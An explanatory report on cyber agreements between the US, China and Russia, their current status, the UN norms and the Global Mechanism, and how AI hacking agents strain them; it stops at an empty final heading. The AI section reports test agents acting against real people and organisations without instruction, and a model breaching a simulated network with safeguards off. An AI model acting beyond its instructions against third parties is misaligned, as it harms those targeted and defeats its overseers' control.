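# Cyber agreements between rival states and how well they fit advanced AI

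## What cyber agreements between rivals cover, and what AI has changed

Cyber agreements are promises between governments about how they will treat one another on computer networks. Since about 2013, the United States, China and Russia have made several on hacking, digital spying and communication in a crisis, some in pairs and some with the rest of the United Nations. Some restrict conduct, but unlike nuclear arms treaties, none limits the weapons a side may hold. Most date from a time when a skilled person had to direct each step of an intrusion. As of late 2026, AI systems can carry out whole intrusions by themselves, and it is unclear how much of the older diplomacy still fits.

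### Spying, attack and crime

The agreements cover spying, disruptive attacks and crime. Spying means getting into a system to copy information. A disruptive attack alters, blocks or destroys something. The usual example is Stuxnet, malicious code that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2010. Crime means hacking for private gain, mainly through ransomware, in which intruders lock a victim's files and demand payment.

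States tolerate a great deal of spying by their rivals. In April 2015 US officials discovered that intruders had taken more than 20 million records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps files on federal employees and applicants. The loss forced the CIA to pull staff out of China in a hurry. Even so, James Clapper, then the head of US intelligence, told senators that the breach was "a form of theft or espionage" rather than an attack, according to Techdirt's *US Intelligence Community's Cavalier Attitude Towards OPM Hack* (2015). His reason was that the intruders had done "no destruction of data or manipulation of data", The District Sentinel reported. Wittes (2015), in *Michael Hayden*, quotes Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the National Security Agency, calling the files a legitimate target and saying that he would have taken the Chinese equivalent without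 a second thought.

Nearly every country punishes foreign spies under its own criminal code, but "there is no anti-espionage treaty", as the Pentagon's chief lawyer put it in 2020. *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a legal guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, quotes that speech. It adds that most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a widely used study of international law in cyberspace, hold that calling an operation "espionage" does not excuse it if it breaks some other rule. But DIIS's *Cyber espionage* points out that what those other rules require on a network is unsettled. Self-interest explains the lack of a treaty better than legal theory does. Governments don't promise not to spy because they want no formal limits on their own agencies, according to World Politics Review's *Expanding International Norms After the U.S.-China Cybertheft Agreement*. A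 state that agreed to stop spying would give up something it does every day in return for a pledge it could hardly check.

Disruptive attacks differ from spying in their effects, since a hospital keeps running after someone copies its files but may not after someone wipes them. Every state accepts that the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force applies in cyberspace, as Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* sets out. States disagree, however, on whether a cyberattack can ever amount to the "armed attack" that would entitle the victim to defend itself by force. A government gives up less by agreeing not to launch disruptive attacks than by agreeing not to spy, because it would rarely use such attacks but gathers intelligence every day.

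The United States has tried to make commercial cyber espionage an exception to the general tolerance of spying. The term means hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of companies, as distinct from spying for national security. According to the prevailing opinion reported by CCDCOE, international law does not recognise this distinction, so it applies only where governments have promised to respect it. The distinction is also hard to police, because it depends on what happens to the data after the theft. Brookings' *To hack, or not to hack?* notes that the United States itself spies on foreign companies, for instance to uncover bribery, but has a long-standing policy of not passing the results to American firms.

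A worse problem is that spying and sabotage may require the same foothold in a system. Klimburg, in *Shades of Cyber Grey*, sorts digital intelligence work into "intercept" (reading traffic off a cable), "access" (reading a database or an email account) and "presence" (running one's own code on the target's machine). Intercept and access usually only let an intruder read data. Presence also lets him interrupt, falsify or destroy, and the defender often cannot tell which of these he intends. A government could therefore mistake routine collection for the opening of a war and retaliate.

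Recent Chinese operations include both spying and intrusions that could enable sabotage. According to CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, the group known as Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone networks and selected individuals to monitor, while Volt Typhoon broke into US military installations overseas in a way that showed it could sabotage them. Analysts distinguish the two kinds of operation largely by the target. Klimburg gives the example of the power grid, which holds few secrets worth stealing, so an intrusion there looks like preparation for an attack.

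Rivals' interests overlap most on crime, at least on paper. They usually promise to help with each other's investigations and to share information. China's president, Xi Jinping, mentioned this cooperation first when he described his 2015 agreement with the United States, whereas President Obama began with the theft of trade secrets.

### The forms an agreement can take

A promise about any of these activities can be a treaty, a political commitment, a norm or a confidence-building measure, and its form determines what one government can demand of another.

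A treaty is legally binding, so a state that breaks one is legally responsible to the other parties, and the text can provide for inspections or a court. But treaties are slow to negotiate and usually need a vote in national legislatures. They also need precise definitions, which are hard to write when the same access to a network can be used for espionage or sabotage. Treaties on cybercrime already exist. The oldest is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which neither China nor Russia has joined. UN members disagree about whether to write a new treaty on state conduct. Digital Watch reports that most countries see no need for one and think it would set security back, while others argue that existing law has gaps that only binding rules can fill.

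A political commitment is a public promise between governments that is not legally binding. Leaders can make one at a summit without a parliament's approval, and the wording can still be exact. In 2015, for example, the US and China promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets to give companies an advantage. If one side breaks the promise, the other cannot take it to court, but it can protest, publish its evidence, impose sanctions or stop keeping its own promise.

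In 2015, UN members endorsed eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. Some of them protect critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals, finance and telecommunications. Because the norms apply to every state, a government can accept them without seeming to give way to a rival. It can later judge that rival's behaviour against them, but cannot use them to force the rival to comply. Governments discuss the norms in the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum that began work in 2026, and still disagree about whether to add new ones or first carry out those they already have.

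A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may do. One example is the UN's points of contact directory, a list of officials whom other governments can reach about a cyber incident. The UN Secretariat sends test messages to see whether anyone answers, and states have given what Digital Watch calls "highly mixed feedback" on the directory's use. Another example is the AI incident channel, a direct line that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up for warnings about serious AI incidents. Such a measure can commit a government to answering a call, but not to telling the truth or stopping the operation that prompted the call.

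Cyber agreements seldom end with an announcement, so their status can be hard to determine. An agreement is in force if no party has ended it and governments still meet under it, use it or reaffirm it. Lawyers use "in force" only for treaties, but here it also covers political promises. An agreement can be in force even if the parties do not comply with it. An agreement is dormant if nobody has ended it but no meeting or use under it is publicly known. Dormant agreements may still be in use, since two governments may well use a hotline without disclosing it. An agreement has lapsed if it has expired, or if a party has suspended or abandoned it.

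### Attribution

Before a government can accuse another of breaking a promise about hacking, it has to establish who carried out the operation and which state, if any, is responsible, a process called attribution. In the technical part of this work, investigators compare tools, servers and working habits with those of known groups. Tying a group to a government usually takes intelligence from other sources as well. The accusing government then makes a political decision about whether to say anything in public.

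The OPM breach shows that a government can publicly suspect a rival of a cyber operation and still decline to accuse it formally. At a conference in June 2015, U.S. intelligence chief James Clapper said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" and that, given the same chance, "I don't think we'd hesitate for a minute". Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach* describes him as the first administration official to voice this suspicion publicly. Asked whether he was confirming China's responsibility, he said only "that's the leading suspect" (Defense Daily, 2015), and his office then said that the investigation was continuing. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the contradiction "an absurd logic", according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. intelligence chief*. The Obama administration later decided not to name China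 formally, despite what Gady's *How the U.S. Is Trying to Shape Norms in Cyberspace* calls convincing evidence.

Attribution has become harder since then. Chinese operators now disguise their traffic behind large covert networks and use legitimate tools already on the victim's system. CSIS argues that these practices, at their present scale, badly weaken older detection methods.

### What AI systems can now do

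The AI systems that matter here are agents, which are models that take a goal and work through many steps alone, running commands, reading the results and trying again. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rates a model "Critical" for cyber risk if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad aim. In November 2026 it gave its GPT-6.2 Astra that rating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then found that Astra broke into its hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). But the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup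 error gave Astra a head start (Thesis9, 2026, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*).

Attackers in the real world mostly use cruder tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers take software that security testers wrote to probe their own clients' defences and run it on cheap AI models. The weaknesses they exploit are not new, the activity is easy to detect, and the NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of it. So far, then, the rise is in the number of attacks, and the laboratory results are better read as a sign of what is coming. The NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*,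 2026).

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and repair them first. AISI, for example, has used them to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and by September software makers were issuing patches at record rates. But for now attackers seem to have the advantage. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, cites Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, as arguing that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A mistake by a defender's AI agent may shut down the network it was meant to protect, while an attacker has little to lose from such mistakes.

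Four features of these systems matter more for diplomacy than their technical detail. The first is speed. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that widely available AI tools now help hackers breach company networks within hours and at any time of day, and governments rarely agree on a message to a rival that fast. The second is low cost, which multiplies attacks and means that a long and skilful operation no longer suggests, as it once did, that a state was paying for it.

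An agreement between two or three governments also does not bind most of the people who could use AI for hacking. Some of the most capable systems are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. In July 2026 AISI reported that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using Artex, currently the most prominent AI hacking tool.

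The older agreements have no real precedent for the last feature, an agent's ability to take actions that no person ordered. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations without being instructed to. AISI found no resulting harm, and it had deliberately given the agents internet access and removed some safeguards. But a pledge not to "conduct or knowingly support" an operation assumes that someone knew about it, which may not be true when an agent acts without instruction.

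### Four views of what rivals should do

Some think states should extend the existing norms simply by saying plainly that they cover AI, since a rule against crippling a hospital already applies whatever tool does the damage. A more modest proposal is to build narrow warning channels, such as the AI incident channel, for the accidents and criminal misuse that all rivals fear, without trying to limit the rest of their competition. Others want governments to rule out particular targets or uses altogether. Klimburg, for example, proposed that spies stay out of power grids. Those who expect little from any promise would rely on securing their own networks and deterring attackers by imposing consequences on them. Some of them, including CSIS, think deterrence in cyberspace has already failed and would focus on defence and a renewed American lead.

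## Bilateral cyber agreements and where they stand

Rival powers made their most specific promises about hacking in bilateral agreements, nearly all of them between 2013 and 2017. The United States agreed with Russia on crisis channels and with China on a ban on commercial cyber espionage. China made the same commitment on espionage to three American allies and signed a broader treaty with Russia. Most of these agreements were supported by regular meetings, expert groups or phone lines. Many of these arrangements have since become inactive, usually without an announcement from either side.

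### The US-Russia measures of June 2013

On 17 June 2013, at a summit in Northern Ireland, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three channels for talking about cyber incidents and a working group to develop further measures. These confidence-building measures were meant, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013), to make it less likely that "a misunderstood cyber incident could create instability or a crisis".

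The channels were meant for different levels of alarm. For routine business, the two countries' computer emergency response teams, the technical offices that help organisations deal with intrusions, would exchange details of malware that seemed to come from each other's territory. A government worried about an incident could send a formal inquiry through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a link that Washington and Moscow had set up in 1987. Officials at the State Department and the Russian defence ministry staffed it around the clock. In a crisis, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator could speak to a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council on a secure voice line that the two governments would add to their existing hotline.

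The channels were at different stages. In their joint statement (White House, 2013), the presidents described the link between technical teams as already established, but said only that they had directed officials to set up the high-level line.

The working group belonged to the Bilateral Presidential Commission, which ran US-Russian cooperation on many subjects. The group first met in Washington on 21 and 22 November 2013, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission* (2013). Four months later, Russia annexed Crimea. The United States suspended the commission in response, and the working group lapsed too.

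The three channels did not depend on the commission, and at least Moscow continued to treat them as in effect. In September 2020 Putin publicly proposed a reset in relations on information security. He named all three channels and asked that both sides keep them working without interruption.

The nuclear link is in the best condition. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the US election, and Russia used it in November 2024 to notify Washington shortly before firing a new type of ballistic missile at Ukraine. The link therefore still worked after the full-scale invasion of 2022. But a missile notification does not show that either government would still use it for a cyber inquiry, so the link's cyber role is best described as dormant.

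The voice line has probably lapsed. In May 2018 the White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator, which was responsible for the American end of the line. Other officials handled the two countries' ransomware talks in 2021. In April 2022 Oleg Khramov, a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, said that the United States had withdrawn from those talks and closed the channel. It is unclear whether he also meant the 2013 line.

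The current status of the exchange between technical teams is the hardest to determine. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US federal body for civilian network defence, has since absorbed the American team, US-CERT, and it is unclear whether the two sides still send each other anything.

### The US-China agreement of September 2015

The agreement with China came out of a threat of US sanctions. In the summer of 2015, news reports suggested that the Obama administration was about to sanction Chinese state-owned companies and senior officials for cyber theft, just before Xi Jinping's first summit in Washington. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate, according to Segal's testimony to a US congressional commission, *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge* (2022). Obama and Xi announced the agreement in the White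 House Rose Garden on 25 September.

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) sets out the cyber terms in four points. Under the first, each government agreed to give timely responses when the other asked for information or assistance about malicious cyber activity. Each also agreed to cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and curb malicious activity from its own territory, and to report the results "as appropriate". Cooperation had to be consistent with each country's own laws, which left either side plenty of room to refuse.

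The best-known point is a pledge by each government not to "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The pledge applies only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

Nearly every phrase in that sentence narrows the promise. It binds governments, so a private hacker's theft breaks it only if a government knowingly supported the theft. A government that failed to notice what its contractors were doing could say it had kept its word, and perhaps so could one that deliberately avoided finding out. Intent also matters, so an agency may steal the design of a fighter jet for its own air force, but not to help a manufacturer win export orders. The pledge doesn't cover the theft of personnel files from the OPM or an attack on a power grid.

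The pledge to cooperate on investigations partly makes up for the word "knowingly" in the trade-secrets pledge. Once American officials have sent Beijing the details of an intrusion from Chinese territory and asked for help, China can no longer easily claim that it did not know. The two pledges together work better than the trade-secrets pledge alone, provided that officials send these requests and get answers.

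The two sides also promised to "further identify and promote appropriate norms of state behavior in cyberspace". They welcomed the report by a group of UN experts, published that July, which contained the eleven norms, and agreed to create a senior experts' group to continue discussing norms.

The two governments also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which would meet before the end of 2015 and twice a year after that, mainly to review how promptly and how well each side answered the other's requests. Officials would be able to escalate disputes over those requests through a hotline. This hotline was for police matters, a much narrower purpose than that of the one Obama and Putin had announced for managing a crisis.

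#### The machinery at work, 2015 to 2017

The ministerial dialogue met more or less on schedule at first. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side, and Guo Shengkun, the minister of public security, the Chinese side. At the opening session in Washington on 1 December 2015, they agreed on guidelines for what requests for help should contain and how quickly the other side should answer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) lists China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, among those present. The ministers still had to work out what the hotline was for and how to use it.

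By the next session, in June 2016, officials had run a joint tabletop exercise, talking through an imagined incident, and had settled the hotline's scope and procedures. They planned to test the line before September. According to "The World and Japan" Database's *Joint Summary of Outcomes* (2016), they also decided to share malware samples regularly and to work together on particular crimes, including phishing, online gun trafficking and the distribution of child abuse images. Neither government has much reason to shield the people who commit these crimes.

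At the third session, on 7 December 2016, six weeks before Donald Trump took office, the ministers welcomed the launch of the hotline and planned to keep using a joint status report to track individual cases. They also repeated the pledge on trade secrets. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) shows that they recommended holding the dialogue once a year instead of twice, with a fourth round in 2017.

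The senior experts' group, the part of the agreement meant to address state conduct rather than crime, did much less. According to Segal, it met once, in May 2016, under the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry.

Trump and Xi reorganised the talks in April 2017 at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, agreeing on four new dialogues. Cybercrime went to the Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, which USITO's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue Held* describes as continuing and expanding the 2015 dialogue. Discussion of stability and international standards moved to a separate Diplomatic and Security Dialogue, which met that June.

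The law enforcement dialogue met on 4 October 2017. Cyber issues now shared the agenda with the deportation of Chinese nationals, the fentanyl trade and the pursuit of fugitives. The ministers still restated the 2015 consensus, including the trade-secrets pledge almost word for word, and declared that all the documents from the three earlier rounds "remain valid". They said they intended to "maintain and make full use of" the hotline and hoped for enough progress to hold another session in 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) still lists the promotion of norms among the agreed points but omits the experts' group.

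#### Its status since 2017

No later session of the dialogue is publicly known, and neither government has announced its end. In July 2018 the State Department said it was still "monitoring" China's commitment and might "pursue opportunities for continued dialogue" (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). By then the US Trade Representative had formally accused China of breaking the pledge, which presupposes that the pledge still applied. In January 2019 the Carnegie Endowment (2019) still listed the 2015 and 2017 dialogues as existing channels.

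American and Chinese officials have discussed hacking since then, but outside these mechanisms. They discussed Volt Typhoon, the intrusions into American infrastructure, at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he told reporters that he had raised cybersecurity with Xi and that Xi had talked about American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too", Trump added. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed* calls this a notable concession and suggests that the president no longer had much interest in his predecessor's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable spying. At their Washington summit that September, the two leaders agreed on two new arrangements, the AI incident channel and a memorandum about crisis communication between their militaries,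 as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

The trade-secrets pledge, the ministerial dialogue and its 2017 successor are therefore dormant. The hotline is too, as far as anyone outside the two governments can tell. The experts' group is formally dormant but has probably lapsed, since it met once and then dropped out of the official summary.

One reason is that Washington wanted these talks more than Beijing did. Segal observes that China often treated cyber discussions as a bargaining point, offering or withdrawing them depending on the state of the relationship. For example, it cancelled a military dialogue on cyber issues in May 2014 after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking. Under those conditions, regular meetings can lapse simply because nobody schedules the next one.

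The armed forces also had little part in the agreement. Neither country's defence ministry was listed for the ministerial dialogue, and the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2019 that without the militaries such channels were "far from sufficient" to prevent a dangerous incident. It suggested extending the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries to cyber crises. In September 2015 the two countries completed a new annex on crisis communications to an earlier military memorandum, but kept it separate from the cyber commitments. Reviving everything from 2015 would therefore restore a forum for police and prosecutors, but provide no obvious place to discuss an intrusion that looked like preparation for war.

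### China's pledges to Britain, Australia and Canada

China made the same kind of promise to three American allies. Britain's came first, during Xi's state visit to London about a month after the Washington summit, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Australia announced its version in April 2017 and Canada in June 2017, although Segal places all three in the months after the summit.

The texts follow the American one closely. In each, both sides promise not to "conduct or support" the theft of trade secrets for competitive advantage, but the British and Australian versions omit the word "knowingly", which the Canadian version keeps. On a strict reading, China therefore owes Britain and Australia slightly more than it owes the United States, because it cannot excuse its support for a thief by saying that it did not know about the theft. There is no sign, though, that any of the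 governments bargained over the word.

These pledges had fewer formal mechanisms behind them than the American deal. The Australian and Canadian pledges came out of security dialogues between senior officials that covered hacking among other subjects. Britain's appeared in the joint statement on Xi's visit, in which the two governments also agreed to create a similar dialogue. Australia and China also agreed to set up a separate mechanism for discussing cybersecurity and cybercrime. None of the pledges has an end date, but it is unclear whether officials still meet under them or regard them as current.

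China's similar agreements with Britain, Australia and Canada mainly made the American idea of a rule against commercial cyber espionage look less like a private bargain. In November 2015 the G20, which includes both Russia and China, accepted the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) argues that the deal between Obama and Xi made this much easier because the two countries had such weight in the world economy, and that the wider rule depends on whether they keep to their own agreement. A dormant US-China agreement therefore also weakens the rule for Britain, Australia and Canada.

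### The Russia-China agreement of May 2015

Russia and China signed an agreement on "international information security" on 8 May 2015. Korzak (2015), in *The Next Level For Russia-China Cyberspace Cooperation*, calls it a treaty and notes that some had called it a "nonaggression pact" for cyberspace. Unlike the American deals, which are political commitments, it has numbered articles, a procedure for entering into force and an annex of definitions. The articles described here come from the draft in the Russian government's *О подписании Соглашения между Правительством Российской Федерации и Правительством Китайской Народной Республики* (2015), an order of 30 April that authorised the signing and allowed negotiators only minor changes.

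Article 4 contains the non-attack pledge. It gives each side an equal right to protect its "information resources" against unlawful use and unauthorised interference, including computer attacks. Each side promises not to take such actions against the other and to help the other protect itself.

The definitions in the annex make this pledge very broad. "Information resources" covers networks, equipment, information and information flows. A "computer attack" is a deliberate action by software against a system to disrupt it or breach the security of the information it handles, so copying secret files counts as an attack. Read literally, Russia and China promised not to spy on each other's computers at all, for military or commercial purposes, a promise that states are supposed never to make. It is hard to believe that either intelligence service took it that way. More likely, the drafters wanted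 a broad statement of mutual respect for sovereignty and did not expect anyone to hold them to the definitions.

Article 2 lists the threats that the two governments want to counter, and it reflects an idea of security far from the American one. American officials would recognise some of the threats: acts of aggression, damage to infrastructure, terrorism and crime. But the list also includes the use of technology to interfere in a state's internal affairs, disturb public order or destabilise its politics. The final item is the spread of information that harms another state's political and economic system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". The annex defines the "information space" to include effects on individual and public consciousness.

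For American officials, cybersecurity means protecting computers and the data on them. Under the Russian and Chinese concept, a news article or a protest video can be a threat even if no one has broken into anything. A state that accepted this concept could accuse a foreign newspaper, or the government that declined to silence it, of a hostile act. All three powers can therefore issue a statement about "security" without agreeing on what they want to prevent. The difference also affects what each would want from AI. A model that writes persuasive political messages clearly falls within Article 2, but it has little to do with cybersecurity as Washington uses the term.

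The two governments listed fifteen areas of planned cooperation, including channels for responding jointly to threats, exchanges between police forces and between computer emergency teams, protection of critical infrastructure, joint research and the training of students. They also agreed to coordinate their positions in the UN and other international bodies. Officials would meet for consultations, normally twice a year, alternating between the two countries, and either side could request extra meetings. The governments would settle disputes by negotiation, and the agreement provides for no court or inspectors.

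The agreement has no end date, and either government can leave on 90 days' notice. Neither is known to have given notice. When Xi and Putin met in February 2022, their joint statement cited the 2015 agreement and promised a plan for further cooperation under it. *From Normative to Operational* (Song-Pehamberger, 2026) describes how the two countries' diplomats have since worked closely on cyber questions at the UN, although each government has continued to bring its own proposals. The agreement is therefore very probably in force. It is unclear when the twice-yearly consultations last took place.

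### The US-China science and technology agreement

The last of these texts is the US-China agreement on science and technology, which Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979 as a general framework under which government agencies and laboratories could work together. It contains no promise about hacking. The agreement used to be renewed routinely, but after the usual five-year term ran out in August 2023, the two governments could agree only on two six-month extensions, while members of Congress argued that the agreement helped China's military. The second extension expired in August 2024.

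On 13 December 2024, the United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement for five years, backdated to that August, in a much narrower form. It now covers only basic research and excludes AI, quantum computing and other critical and emerging technologies. The United States also obtained terms on the safety of its researchers and on equal access to data.

The exclusion is an obstacle to American and Chinese government scientists studying the dangers of AI together. Their framework for joint work covers fields such as weather, earthquakes and public health, but not testing whether an AI model can hack into a power station. Such work would need a separate decision by political leaders. Under its terms, the agreement is in force until August 2029.

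### Status in December 2026

| Agreement | Date | Promise | Machinery | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Russia working group | June 2013 | Assess new threats and propose joint measures | Group under the Bilateral Presidential Commission; first met November 2013 | Lapsed; US suspended the commission in 2014 |
| US-Russia technical exchange | June 2013 | Share signs of attacks from each other's territory | Link between computer emergency teams | Unclear |
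| US-Russia formal inquiries | June 2013 | Allow urgent questions about cyber incidents | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Link working in November 2024; cyber role dormant |
| US-Russia voice line | June 2013 | Allow senior officials to manage a cyber crisis | Line between the White House and Russia's Security Council | Probably lapsed; US post abolished in 2018 |
| US-China cyber agreement | September 2015 | No commercial cyber espionage; help with investigations; promotion of norms | Ministerial dialogue, last met December 2016; hotline; experts' group, met once in May 2016 | Dormant; experts' group probably lapsed |
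| US-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue | April 2017 | Continue the 2015 commitments | Ministerial meeting, only known session October 2017 | Dormant |
| China-UK pledge | October 2015 | No commercial cyber espionage | Senior security dialogue | Unclear |
| China-Australia pledge | April 2017 | No commercial cyber espionage | Senior security dialogue; planned cyber mechanism | Unclear |
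| China-Canada pledge | June 2017 | No commercial cyber espionage | Senior security dialogue | Unclear |
| Russia-China information security agreement | May 2015 | No computer attacks on each other; joint response to threats, including harmful content | Consultations, normally twice a year; latest date unclear | Very probably in force; cited by both leaders in February 2022 |
| US-China science and technology agreement | 1979, renewed December 2024 | Cooperation in basic research, without AI and other critical technologies | Joint projects between agencies and laboratories | In force on its terms until August 2029 |

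## Multilateral cyber agreements and where they stand

Rival powers have also joined larger groups of states in making promises about hacking, above all at the United Nations. These promises have lasted better than the bilateral ones, partly because a forum of 193 members keeps meeting even when two of them have stopped talking. They are also looser, since nearly all are political commitments or confidence-building measures, and the only treaties among them deal with crime.

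### The eleven UN norms

Russia first brought information security to the UN in 1998. For most of the next two decades, Groups of Governmental Experts handled the issue. These committees of 15 to 20 government nominees met in private and could issue a report only if every member agreed. According to Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, they issued reports in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021.

The 2015 group that wrote the norms had experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia. They finished in June, three months before Obama and Xi announced their own agreement. The General Assembly then called on all members to be guided by the experts' report, in a resolution summarised in Digital Watch's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*.

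The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) uses the term "ICTs", for information and communications technologies, where most people would say computers and networks. The norms are as follows, with the original wording where it matters most:

1. States should cooperate to make ICTs more secure and to prevent harmful practices.
2. After an incident, they should consider all the relevant information, including the wider context and the difficulty of attribution.
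3. They "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" involving ICTs.
4. They should consider how best to exchange information and help each other prosecute terrorists and criminals.
5. They should respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression.
6. A state "should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity" that is "contrary to its obligations under international law" and that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or "otherwise impairs the use and operation" of such infrastructure "to provide services to the public".
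7. States should "take appropriate measures to protect their critical infrastructure from ICT threats".
8. They should "respond to appropriate requests for assistance" from a state "whose critical infrastructure is subject to malicious ICT acts". They should also respond to "appropriate requests to mitigate malicious ICT activity" against such infrastructure when it is "emanating from their territory", with "due regard for sovereignty".
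9. They should take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain trustworthy, and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions.
10. They should "encourage responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities" and "share associated information on available remedies", so as to "limit and possibly eliminate potential threats" to ICTs and the infrastructure that depends on them.
11. They should not harm another state's authorised computer emergency response teams, or use their own for malicious activity abroad.

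The sixth norm matters most between rivals. It covers only activity that breaks international law and intentionally causes damage or impairment. A state that plants code in another's power grid and leaves it there has arguably damaged nothing yet. Meyer cites such implants as a sign that states often ignore the norms. He is probably right about what the experts meant to prevent, but an accused government could argue that the wording does not cover implants. Each government also decides which of its own systems are critical.

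The third and eighth norms work together much as the US-China pledges on trade secrets and investigations do, because a government that receives a detailed request for help can no longer claim ignorance. But it can still call the request inappropriate or an affront to its sovereignty.

None of the eleven norms mentions espionage. The experts also wrote that norms do not "limit or prohibit action that is otherwise consistent with international law", so a government that endorses them remains legally free to do anything international law already allows.

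All three powers accepted the norms and none has renounced them, so they are in force in the sense used here. The powers disagree about what should come next. The 2015 report merely takes note of a rival code of conduct that China and Russia had proposed with four Central Asian states. Russia still wants a binding treaty, while the United States has long preferred that states carry out the existing norms.

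### The working group of 2021 to 2025

The next expert group failed to agree in 2017. The UN then ran two processes side by side: another expert group, which the United States favoured, and a working group open to every member, which Russia had proposed. Both produced reports in 2021, and the UN continued with the open format. A second working group began that year under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador, and held eleven week-long sessions.

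The UN's open-ended working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, and the General Assembly later endorsed it, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) reaffirms the eleven norms without adding to them. Governments left open the possibility of further norms and of binding obligations, but recommended only that discussion continue. They also did not adopt a proposed checklist of steps for carrying out each norm. Digital Watch reports that several states doubted whether one list could suit countries in such different circumstances.

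The working group said little about AI. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the group's report acknowledges a need to keep AI systems and their training data secure. The report also notes that some non-state groups have shown abilities that only states used to have. The group's more lasting results were the points of contact directory, a list of eight voluntary confidence-building measures, and a permanent body to succeed it.

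### How the Global Mechanism works

That successor, the Global Mechanism, held its first, organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026 and elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, as chair for two years. It covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and capacity-building. Capacity-building means helping states, mostly poorer ones, acquire the skills and institutions to protect their networks.

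Members meet for two separate weeks a year. One week is the plenary, which makes the decisions. In the other, two informal thematic groups hear from experts and work through particular problems, one on specific security challenges and the other on capacity-building. The groups can send draft recommendations to the plenary but cannot adopt anything themselves.

The Global Mechanism will hold a review conference every five years. The first is due in 2030, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*, though Meyer had earlier given a provisional date of 2031. That conference will decide how many thematic groups to keep and what they should cover. The Mechanism has no end date, so the conference will not decide whether it continues.

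Every decision needs consensus, which gives each state what EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* calls "a de facto veto". Russia and Iran want the same rule to govern everything the thematic groups do, from their agendas to their dealings with outsiders, according to Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026). The rule makes agreement harder, but it probably also explains why Washington, Beijing and Moscow all take part, since no majority can impose a commitment on them.

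Permanence also has a drawback. EU Cyber Direct argues that the working group reached agreement largely because its mandate was running out, and that a body without a deadline will need another source of urgency. The review conference may provide one, but four years is a long time to wait.

### What the July 2026 plenary settled

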